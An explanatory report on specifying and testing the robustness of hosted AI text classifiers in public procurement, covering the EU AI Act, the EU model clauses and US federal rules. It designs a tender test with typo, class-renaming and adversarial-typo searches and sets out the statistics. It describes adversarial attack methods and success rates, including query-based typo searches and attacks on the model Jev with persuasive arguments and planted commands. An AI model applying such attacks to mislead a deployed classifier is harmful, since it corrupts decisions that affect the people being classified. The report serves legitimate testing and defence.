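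It also does not set a method of measurement. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions, which they think earlier legal work had neglected. The choice of method can change whether a system meets a legal limit. Hu and colleagues' attack success rate for character edits on Jev is 24.1% or about 18%, depending on how a tester counts altered messages that fail the label-consistency check, so Jev could exceed or meet a 20% limit on the same test data.

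Published standards cover related topics. IEEE 3119 covers buying AI, ISO/IEC TS 4213 measuring classification performance, and the ISO/IEC 24029 series the robustness of neural networks. NIST, the American standards institute, has a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A tender can cite any of these for shared terms and methods, but it should still specify which misspellings and class names the test will use and what result is good enough, since these depend on the buyer's own messages.

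### Who is covered, and from when

Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of fields where stand-alone systems can count as high-risk. A classifier that sorts job applications could therefore fall under the article, but an ordinary spam filter or helpdesk classifier probably would not.

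The duty does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for stand-alone systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems that form part of regulated products, such as medical devices, it takes effect on 2 August 2028. The amending law cites the late preparation of technical standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

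If a supplier puts a high-risk classifier on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only if its design later changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, suppliers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A company that buys a classifier for job applications in late 2026 may therefore never be able to invoke Article 15 for that version, and has to write the robustness requirements it needs into the contract.

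### The EU model clauses

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) give public bodies a ready-made schedule for such a contract. The clauses are a working document, not an official Commission position. Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* describes them as non-binding, so they oblige a supplier only when a buyer includes them in an agreement. The Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* also describes a light version for AI that is not high-risk, which is the natural starting point for a public helpdesk.

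Under the high-risk version, the supplier must test the system before delivery against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that are set beforehand and suit the system's intended purpose. The buyer can require the supplier to run the tests in the buyer's environment. The supplier must document the tests and hand over the records by delivery. The technical documentation must include the metrics used for accuracy and robustness, along with test logs and reports dated and signed by the responsible people.

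That is a good framework for evidence, but the clauses contain no numbers. They don't mention typos or renamed classes either. Two annexes are meant to supply the detail:

- Annex G covers accuracy. Its whole text is "Describe here the required levels of accuracy."
- Annex H covers robustness, safety and cybersecurity. It calls for a description of the supplier's technical and organisational measures, and repeats much of the language of Article 15, including the reference to inputs designed to cause mistakes.

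Annex G provides for a level of accuracy, while Annex H provides only for measures. A supplier could satisfy a loosely written Annex H by putting a spelling corrector in front of the classifier, whether or not the corrector helps. A buyer who wants a result should put it in Annex G. Accuracy on misspelled messages and accuracy with the buyer's own class names are both levels of accuracy, so Annex G can list them beside clean accuracy.

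The definition of "intended purpose" also helps the buyer, because it includes the specific context and conditions of use that the buyer specifies. If the contract records that staff will rename and add classes, tests suited to the intended purpose have to include new names. Otherwise, the supplier can reasonably test a single list of class names.

Whoever chooses the metrics has some influence over the outcome. The clauses require the parties to define the metrics in advance but don't assign the choice to either side. A contract that only requires "robustness testing" would let the supplier report whichever measure gives the smallest figure.

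In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells criticises this part of the clauses in particular, writing that the revision left the article on accuracy and robustness unchanged except for a new paragraph that refers to the AI Act. The criticism seems fair for a buyer without technical staff, who gets two nearly empty annexes for the hardest part of the contract. Some of the blanks are unavoidable, since one figure could hardly suit both a spam filter under constant attack and a classifier for internal memos, but worked examples for common kinds of system would have helped.

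The enforcement terms are better developed, though they are useful only if the contract sets definite requirements to audit against. The supplier must keep the system compliant until the agreement ends and correct any failure immediately. The buyer may audit the system once per calendar year, or after any substantial modification, and may use an independent auditor. If the audit finds defects, the supplier must fix them within a reasonable period set by the buyer or be in default.

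### Federal agencies and their own test data

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) sets out how US federal agencies must buy AI. This memorandum from Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, is usually cited as M-25-22. It binds agencies, which then bind their suppliers by contract. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to options to renew older contracts after that date. It does not cover national security systems or the intelligence agencies.

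The memorandum also exempts common commercial products that merely contain some AI. Its example is a word processor that corrects spelling, which is the memorandum's only reference to spelling. A spam filter inside a widely sold e-mail package would probably be exempt too, but a separately purchased ticket classifier would not.

The provisions on testing differ a good deal in force:

| Provision | Force |
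|---|---|
| Test the proposed systems before choosing one | must, as far as practicable |
| Secure the right to evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter | must |
| Use test data that the agency has defined in independent evaluations | must |
| Keep these data from the supplier and make them resemble real use | should |
| Require new versions to meet performance standards, or return to the old version | encouraged |
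| Require notice before new AI features arrive | should consider |

None of these sets a level of accuracy or mentions altered text or changed classes. The provision on test data still covers part of the problem. If the data have to resemble real use as closely as possible, the agency should test with raw messages from its own inbox, including their natural typos, rather than a tidied archive. For a decision model, a realistic test would also use the agency's own class names and definitions. The raw messages will include adversarial typos only if attackers have already sent some to the agency.

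A supplier that runs its own tests can train on the test messages and pass without making its model more robust. Keeping the test data from the supplier addresses this weakness. The EU clauses let a supplier use the buyer's data only to perform the agreement, but that might well include improving the system.

Test messages are hard to keep secret with a hosted model because they all go to the supplier's servers. Vought suggests that agencies consider a test environment on their own networks, but the supplier must be willing to install the model there. If the model stays on the supplier's servers, a separate rule in the memorandum gives some protection by requiring contracts to permanently prohibit the use of non-public agency data, and of the results, to train commercial models without the agency's explicit consent. The agency can also simply keep the correct answers to itself.

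Agencies may let the supplier do the testing instead. They must then monitor it closely and require results detailed enough for others to verify or reproduce, where practicable. For a misspelling test, the results would have to include the altered messages as well as the final percentage, because otherwise a reader can't tell whether the edits changed the correct class.

To search for adversarial typos, a buyer needs both test data and permission to send the classifier many requests. At Charmer's query rate against Jev, a test of 200 messages would take about 1.15 million requests. An operator who blocks such runs, as Vitorino and colleagues advised, would also block the buyer's test, because it looks the same as an attack. Under the memorandum, suppliers must provide the access and time that an independent evaluation needs. A private buyer would have to negotiate the same permission and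 agree with the supplier on who pays for the requests.

### New versions and new class names

A later federal clause deals more directly with models that change during a contract. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many parts of the US government, issued it on 28 September 2026, effective 19 October. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* describes it as a "class deviation", which remains policy until the GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rule. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the clause applies to new GSA solicitations from the effective date and that contracting officers may add it to existing contracts.

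According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the GSA clause applies only when a large language model is a material feature of what the government is buying and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. A ticket classifier built on an ordinary language model could meet both conditions. A decision model generates no text, so whether the clause covers it will depend on how the clause defines a large language model.

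Where it applies, the government may run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". An agency could presumably include misspellings and renamed classes among those factors. The contractor must also report any material change that degrades performance or the truthfulness of outputs within seven calendar days. The government may suspend use of the model at any time.

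A supplier can report only the declines it notices. The later release of Ru-Jev, for example, was better with jargon as class names but worse on news headlines. A supplier who had checked only the jargon would have announced an improvement, in good faith, to a customer who sorts headlines. The EU clauses have a similar gap. They require a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which means an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose, but somebody has to rerun the tests to find out whether an upgrade has affected compliance.

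Vought encourages agencies to require that new versions meet performance standards before deployment. This avoids the circularity, because any upgrade has to be tested first. It is the most useful of these provisions for a hosted classifier, but also one of the weakest, since agencies are free to leave it out.

A new class name usually triggers no duty to reassess or report. The EU duty to reassess arises when the supplier modifies the system, and the GSA clause places its reporting duty on the contractor. If a helpdesk manager renames "technical" as "Tier 2", the model and its version number stay the same, even though every request now contains a different string. The contract can give the buyer the right to test after such a change, but the buyer has to remember to use it.

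## Designing the check for a tender

The right to test is worth little unless the buyer has a test ready to run. As an illustration, take a public body that wants a hosted decision model to route incoming letters to 18 departments. The body is fictional, and so are its figures, except where a source is named. For each bidder it runs the following:

| Part of the test | Requests | Measure | Pass mark |
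|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 letters as they arrived | 1,000 | clean accuracy | at least 85% |
| The same requests, four more times | 4,000 | re-send rate | none |
| Natural typos, one per letter and then three | 2,000 | net loss of accuracy | at most 5 points |
| Departments renamed in three ways | 3,000 | net loss of accuracy | at most 3 points |
| Adversarial typos in 200 of the letters, up to two each | up to 200,000 | robust accuracy | at least 60% |

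The net loss is clean accuracy minus accuracy after the change.

### A precedent from 2020

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) presented CheckList, a method that tests a language program only through its inputs and outputs, as software engineers often do. One kind of CheckList test changes the input in a way that shouldn't affect the answer and counts how often the answer changes. This test can be run without knowing the correct answers, so they could use unlabelled tweets to airlines.

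A November 2019 test covered the sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, using the paid interfaces open to any customer. Swapping two neighbouring letters made Microsoft's service fail on 5.6% of the tweets, Google's on 10.2% and Amazon's on 10.4%. BERT and RoBERTa, which had been trained on film reviews, failed on 5.2% and 3.8%. Adding a random web address or user name made the commercial services fail more often, at rates of 9.6%, 13.4% and 24.8% respectively. These rates are historical and don't apply to any service now on sale.

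CheckList needs two changes before the public body can use it. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a failure only if the answer changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1. That filters out noise, but it would also miss a letter sent to the wrong place because its probability for the housing department fell from 0.52 to 0.47. The body therefore counts every changed answer and measures the noise separately. Ribeiro and colleagues also warn that CheckList doesn't directly cover worst-case security problems, so the body needs a separate search for adversarial typos.

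The method found faults that ordinary testing had missed. Microsoft's own team spent about five hours using it, implemented about 20 tests and found many previously unknown bugs in a service that already had many customers.

### Letters and typos

The body draws 1,000 letters at random from the past year's post and leaves the spelling as it is. Two clerks independently decide where each letter belongs, and a third settles disagreements. The body can't use the old routing records as an answer key, because they contain the mistakes it wants to get rid of.

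A department that receives 0.5% of the post will have about five letters in this sample. The body therefore draws extra letters until every department has at least 40, but uses the extras only to assess individual departments. Counting them in the overall result would give the small departments too much weight. The body also sets aside 300 letters for writing the definitions and another 1,000 as a reserve.

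For natural typos, a clerk lists misspellings found in the post together with the intended words, and a program puts them into letters where those words occur. Where the list falls short, the program simulates keyboard slips. It makes two versions of each letter, one with a single typo and one with three. Three typos are a much larger share of a 20-word complaint than of a 300-word letter, so the body also reports the results by length.

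Adversarial typos need a separate search on each bidder's model, with up to 1,000 queries per letter. The search can't change digits, since a wrong case number could change where a letter belongs. When the search finds a harmful version of a letter, the body sends that version three more times and counts it only if at least two of the replies are wrong, the rule that Hu and colleagues used. Without these repeats, a search through 1,000 noisy replies could stop at a chance error.

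People then check that the correct department is still the same. Lan and colleagues used language models for this check. The reviewers see the altered letter but not the reference answer or the model's answer. They review all the natural typos before anyone runs the model, because reviewing only the typos that caused errors can only lower the failure rate. If they reject an adversarial version, the search resumes with its remaining budget.

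### Renaming the departments

Staff write three new sets of names for the 18 departments. One uses the names they use among themselves ("permits desk"), one uses abbreviations ("PRM") and one uses codes ("D-07"). The definitions, the number of departments and their order stay the same. Another run without definitions shows how much the model depends on them. This run has no pass mark, because nobody could route a letter to "D-07" without being told what it means.

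The staff should write these names themselves, since the invented vocabularies in the Ru-Jev study don't show what real offices call things. Sending one empty letter with each set of names also helps. If many real letters receive the same answer as the empty one, as Azizi and colleagues found with "escalate" and "hold", the model may be favouring a name regardless of the letter's content.

### Measuring the noise

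Published figures for how often Jev changes its answer when sent the same question again vary too much to reuse. *Prism-1* (2026) reports that Jev gave different answers to identical copies of a question in 1.3% of cases, and that Mercury Decide, another hosted model, did so in 0.7%. Tang and Zheng cite a study in which 4 of Jev's 510 labels (0.8%) changed, while Zhang and colleagues measured 4.7% on table rows. Hosting also seems to matter. In *JevBench* (2026), all 22 models that ran on the tester's own servers repeated their answers exactly, while two of five hosted models did not.

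The body sends each original request four more times, as *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) did. That study tracked these planned repeats separately from retries after technical errors. This is worth copying because a retry is not a random second sample.

The repeats also help to check the scoring program. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. The body can do the same by entering one set of repeats as if the letters had been altered, and the program should report almost no loss. As a second check, somebody can deliberately scramble the department names, which should produce a large loss. If either check fails, the scoring program probably has a bug.

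### Sixty wrong, fifteen right

Suppose a bidder's model routes 900 of the 1,000 original letters correctly. With one natural typo in each letter, it misroutes 60 of those 900 but correctly routes 15 of the other 100. Accuracy falls from 90% to 85.5%, a net loss of 4.5 points, which appears to meet the 5-point ceiling.

Another sample of letters would have given a somewhat different loss. With b answers turned wrong, c turned right and n letters, the usual approximation is

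standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The standard error here is √(75 − 2.025)/1,000, or 0.85 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 2.8 to 6.2 points. The true loss could well be above the 5-point ceiling, so the bidder has not shown that it meets the ceiling, but the body has not shown that the bidder exceeds it either.

The tender has to specify in advance what happens in this case. If the bidder carries the burden of proof, the whole interval must lie below 5, so a result like this one doesn't pass. The body could then test the reserve letters, but only under a rule set beforehand, because testing until the result looks good would pass weak models. More letters may not help much, since if the loss stayed at 4.5 points, the whole interval would fall below 5 only after about 11,200 letters.

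A better model passes far more easily. If 45 of 1,000 answers turn wrong and 15 turn right, the loss is 3 points and the interval ends at 4.5, below the ceiling of 5. A model with a true loss of 3 points and 6% of its answers changing would pass a test of 1,000 letters about three times in four. In practice, a model therefore needs a true loss of about 3 points or less to have a good chance of passing, and bidders should know this before they make an offer.

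This calculation is paired, because it compares two answers to the same letter. If the body had used 1,000 letters for clean accuracy and a different 1,000 for the typos, the interval would have run from 1.6 to 7.4 points. Matching the paired precision would then take about three times as many letters. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends using question-by-question differences to compare two models, and the same advice applies when the body compares bidders.

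McNemar's test, applied to the same pairs, uses only the 75 answers that changed. If both directions of change were equally likely, a split as uneven as 60 to 15 would occur less than once in a million times, so the typos do cause a loss. The test can't show that the loss is below 5 points.

A supplier can make a finding of "no significant loss" more likely by running a small test. If 6 of 100 answers turn wrong and 2 turn right, the net loss of 4 points is not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval extends to 9.5 points. Such a finding from a test of that size is therefore no evidence of robustness.

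The tender should also specify either the exact or the mid-p version of McNemar's test, because the choice can affect the result when few answers change. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) considers the exact version too cautious and favours the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. For a split of 9 to 2, the exact p-value is 0.065 and the mid-p value is 0.039, so only the mid-p value is below the usual 0.05 limit.

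Making more versions of each letter adds less information than it seems to. With m versions of each of n letters, and a correlation ρ between results on the same letter, the effective number of results is

n·m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If results for versions of the same letter have a correlation of 0.5, testing five versions of each of 1,000 letters gives about as much information as 1,670 independent results, rather than 5,000. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples whole questions for this reason. It also cites a finding by Messing (2026) that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

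### Why 18 departments give a wide interval

The interval from 2.8 to 6.2 accounts for the random choice of letters. It treats the 18 departments as fixed, which is correct as long as the body keeps them and their names. After a reorganisation, the old result covers departments that no longer exist, and the body would want to know how well the model works with departments and names of this kind in general.

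Beskorovainyi measures this uncertainty by resampling in two stages. Applied to the letters, the procedure would be:

1. Draw 18 departments at random from the list, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Within each drawn department, draw letters in the same way.
3. Calculate the loss, and repeat everything a few thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

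If departments differ in how much they lose, the result depends heavily on which ones are drawn. With K departments of equal weight, roughly

standard error² = (spread between departments)²/K + (standard error from letters)²

Suppose the loss varies between departments with a standard deviation of 8 points. The first term alone then gives a standard error of 8/√18, or 1.9 points. Combined with the 0.85 points from the letters, this gives an interval from about 0.4 to 8.6. With a million letters, the second term would be close to zero, but the interval would still run from 0.8 to 8.2. Halving its width would take about 72 departments. For renamed departments, the body can at least have several staff each write a full set of names, which averages out one person's odd choices.

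The two kinds of interval can differ widely, as Beskorovainyi's results show. With all 18 department names as the class options, the later release of Ru-Jev was 10.1 points more accurate than the earlier one. A paired test over the 1,000 questions gave p < 0.001 after correction for the other comparisons. When he resampled the classes, the interval ran from −0.3 to 24 points, so the advantage might not hold for another set of classes.

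NIST's *New Report* warns that common analyses of benchmarks may conflate different notions of performance. Accuracy on these 18 departments and accuracy on similar departments are two such notions. I would base acceptance on the letter interval, since the contract covers only these departments, and use the wider interval when planning a reorganisation.

### Many comparisons at once

Testing the typos and new names takes five comparisons per bidder, or 20 for four bidders. If none of the changes made a difference and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level would be 64%.

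Holm's correction deals with this by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest. With four tests, the smallest must be at most 0.05/4, the next at most 0.05/3, and so on until one fails. If the values are 0.001, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, only the first is significant, because 0.02 is above 0.05/3, or about 0.0167. In the Ru-Jev study, a gain on office slang with a p-value of 0.016 was not significant after correction over 23 comparisons. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, applies the correction to every pair of models.

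The pass marks don't need this correction, because a bidder has to meet all of them. A model that truly exceeds one ceiling can pass only by getting lucky on that part, and adding other parts can't raise its chance of passing. But each added pass mark makes a good model more likely to fail. If the parts are independent, a model with a 90% chance of passing each of five parts has only a 59% chance of passing them all. The body should therefore set few pass marks and treat all other results as information.

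### Choosing the ceilings

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose in *Test Before You Deploy* that buyers write measurable limits for each kind of risk, but they admit to setting their own by intuition. A public body can set limits somewhat better by working out how many letters would be misrouted. Suppose it receives 100,000 letters a year and a fifth contain a typo. If accuracy on those letters falls by 5 percentage points, 1,000 more go to the wrong department. At ten minutes each, redirecting them takes about 167 hours.

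Renaming the classes affects every letter, so a 3-point loss in accuracy would mean 3,000 more misrouted letters. The renaming ceiling is therefore the lower of the two. Both ceilings also need a minimum clean accuracy, because a model that is usually wrong could otherwise meet them.

Whether to report an average or a worst case can matter more than the exact number. Zhang and colleagues found that writing a table row in another format changed 12% to 21% of each model's classifications, but 33.8% of Jev's classifications changed under at least one of six kinds of rewrite. Hu and colleagues found a larger gap. Their attacks on Jev, which included persuasive arguments and planted commands, succeeded in 46.3% of attempts, but at least one method succeeded on 91.5% of the questions.

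The body therefore judges a classifier by its average result on natural typos and its worst-case result on adversarial typos, and it states the number of edits and queries beside the worst-case result.

### Fair conditions for the bidders

Each bidder's model needs its own search, because typos found on one model usually do less harm to others. Every search also needs the same number of queries, because more queries give an attack more chances to succeed. In a sample of 465 attacks of all kinds on Jev, Hu and colleagues found that a single attempt succeeded in 13.1% of cases, the search within 24 queries in 29.0%, and the full search in 43.2%.

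Even with equal budgets, the comparison can be distorted if models return different kinds of output. When a model returns a probability for each department, the search can use those probabilities to detect whether it is getting closer to an error. A model that returns only the chosen department doesn't provide this information, so it may look more robust merely because it is harder to search. The body can require probabilities from every bidder during the test or ignore them for all bidders.

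A search might need fewer queries if it began with words known to change the classifier's answer in many letters. *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (Chandler, 2025) describes free software from MIT that replaces single words. In some applications, about 30 words in a 30,000-word vocabulary accounted for almost half of the changed answers. That work did not test whether typos in those words would be as effective.

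Bidders can also tune a model to a test without seeing its contents, if they know what kind of items it includes. Beskorovainyi, for example, added the Cyrillic spellings of English class names to Ru-Jev's training data after an intermediate release scored only 60.8% on jargon. He knew what kind of words the jargon list contained, though he never trained on the list itself.

The body should therefore publish the edit counts, measures and pass marks, but keep the letters, misspellings and new department names secret. The supplier of a hosted model receives these during the test, so the next round needs different ones.

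The buyer can make the same mistake by rewriting definitions until the test results improve. Tang and Zheng found that at least seven of the 28 early papers on decision models made choices after seeing results. In one paper, repeatedly redesigning the inputs raised the main score from 0.576 to 0.797. The buyer should finish its definitions using the 300 practice letters and freeze them before the test.

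### What it costs

Tang and Zheng give Jev's price as $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output. If a letter with its 18 definitions takes 800 tokens, all 210,000 requests cost about $7. At typical response times of 0.15 to 0.45 seconds, they would take about 9 to 26 hours if the body sent them one after another.

Staff time costs much more. Two clerks who each spend two minutes on each of the 1,000 letters need 67 hours in total. Two reviewers who each spend half a minute on each of the 2,200 altered letters need another 37 hours. Each further bidder adds only about three hours of review, because the natural typos are the same for everyone. A small body that can't afford this could halve the number of letters, but its intervals would be about 40% wider.

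### Testing again after an update

The contract should name the exact model version, and the body should store the version identifier returned with each reply. Hu and colleagues did this and confirmed that every reply came from the version they had requested. However, according to *AI Assurance* (2026), providers retire hosted language models within 12 to 18 months of general release, so a four-year contract would probably go through at least two forced changes of model.

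A service can also change while keeping the same name. Chishti and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on three faults in 2025, one of which misrouted up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 without changing the interface. In their own small trial, a piece of generated code passed all its tests one day and failed one the next. They suspect an unannounced change to the service, though randomness could also explain the failure.

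To catch such changes, the body can send the same 200 letters every week and compare the answers with stored ones. Since 1.3% of answers change when a letter is re-sent, it should expect two or three differences each week. If the differences are independent, eight or more would occur by chance about once in three and a half years, so it would be reasonable to repeat the full test at that point.

For an announced update, *RADE* (2026) recommends testing on a permanent set and a fresh one. The permanent set shows which answers have changed, and the fresh one guards against a model that has been tuned to the old letters. Suppose the new version corrects 45 errors but misclassifies 35 letters that the old version got right. Accuracy rises by one percentage point, but if most of those 35 letters were meant for the same department, its staff are unlikely to consider the update an improvement.

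A classifier needs a new test after retraining, even if the training method is the same. Two runs of Ru-Jev trained by the same method performed differently on the 11 jargon names (paired test, p = 0.0000004).

### Four errors in comparing two releases

Beskorovainyi's first comparison of his two releases showed a clear gain and two large losses, none of which was real. He documents four errors, and a public body could make most of them when retesting a model.

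One was a leak between training and test data. A single random-number generator chose the test rows for all the tasks, so adding class-name variants to one task changed the rows for every later task. As a result, 90.3% of the new test rows for judging whether sentences are grammatical had been in the older release's training data. This made accuracy appear to fall from 90.9% to 64.7%, though the older release scored only 65.0% on rows it hadn't seen. (All three accuracy figures include test sentences that a separate bug had labelled "unacceptable".) The body avoids this leak by storing a fixed list of letters instead of drawing them again for each test.

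Another error was to match the test rows by their text alone, ignoring the class names. This made the newer release seem to improve from 72.2% to 95.4% at detecting toxic comments. The newer release had trained on all five wordings of the two classes, while the older one had trained on only one, and scored 96.1% when tested with it. A fair comparison must keep the whole request the same, including the class names and definitions.

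Beskorovainyi also printed a summary based on a random half of the rows beside a table based on all 10,157, and concluded from that half that the newer release was slightly better calibrated. On all the rows, both releases got exactly 8,120 right, and which one was better calibrated depended on how he split the rows. He withdrew the mistaken figures, which had already appeared in the model's public description.

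A check meant to prevent the last error failed to catch it. Before retraining on another machine, he compared its training data with a local copy, and the file fingerprints and row counts matched. But the local copy was also out of date and lacked the Cyrillic spellings, so the new models trained without them. Counting the distinct class names for one task revealed the problem, since the old data had 120 and the correct data had 198. The public body can guard against the same mistake by having someone read the department names in a few of the actual requests before each retest.
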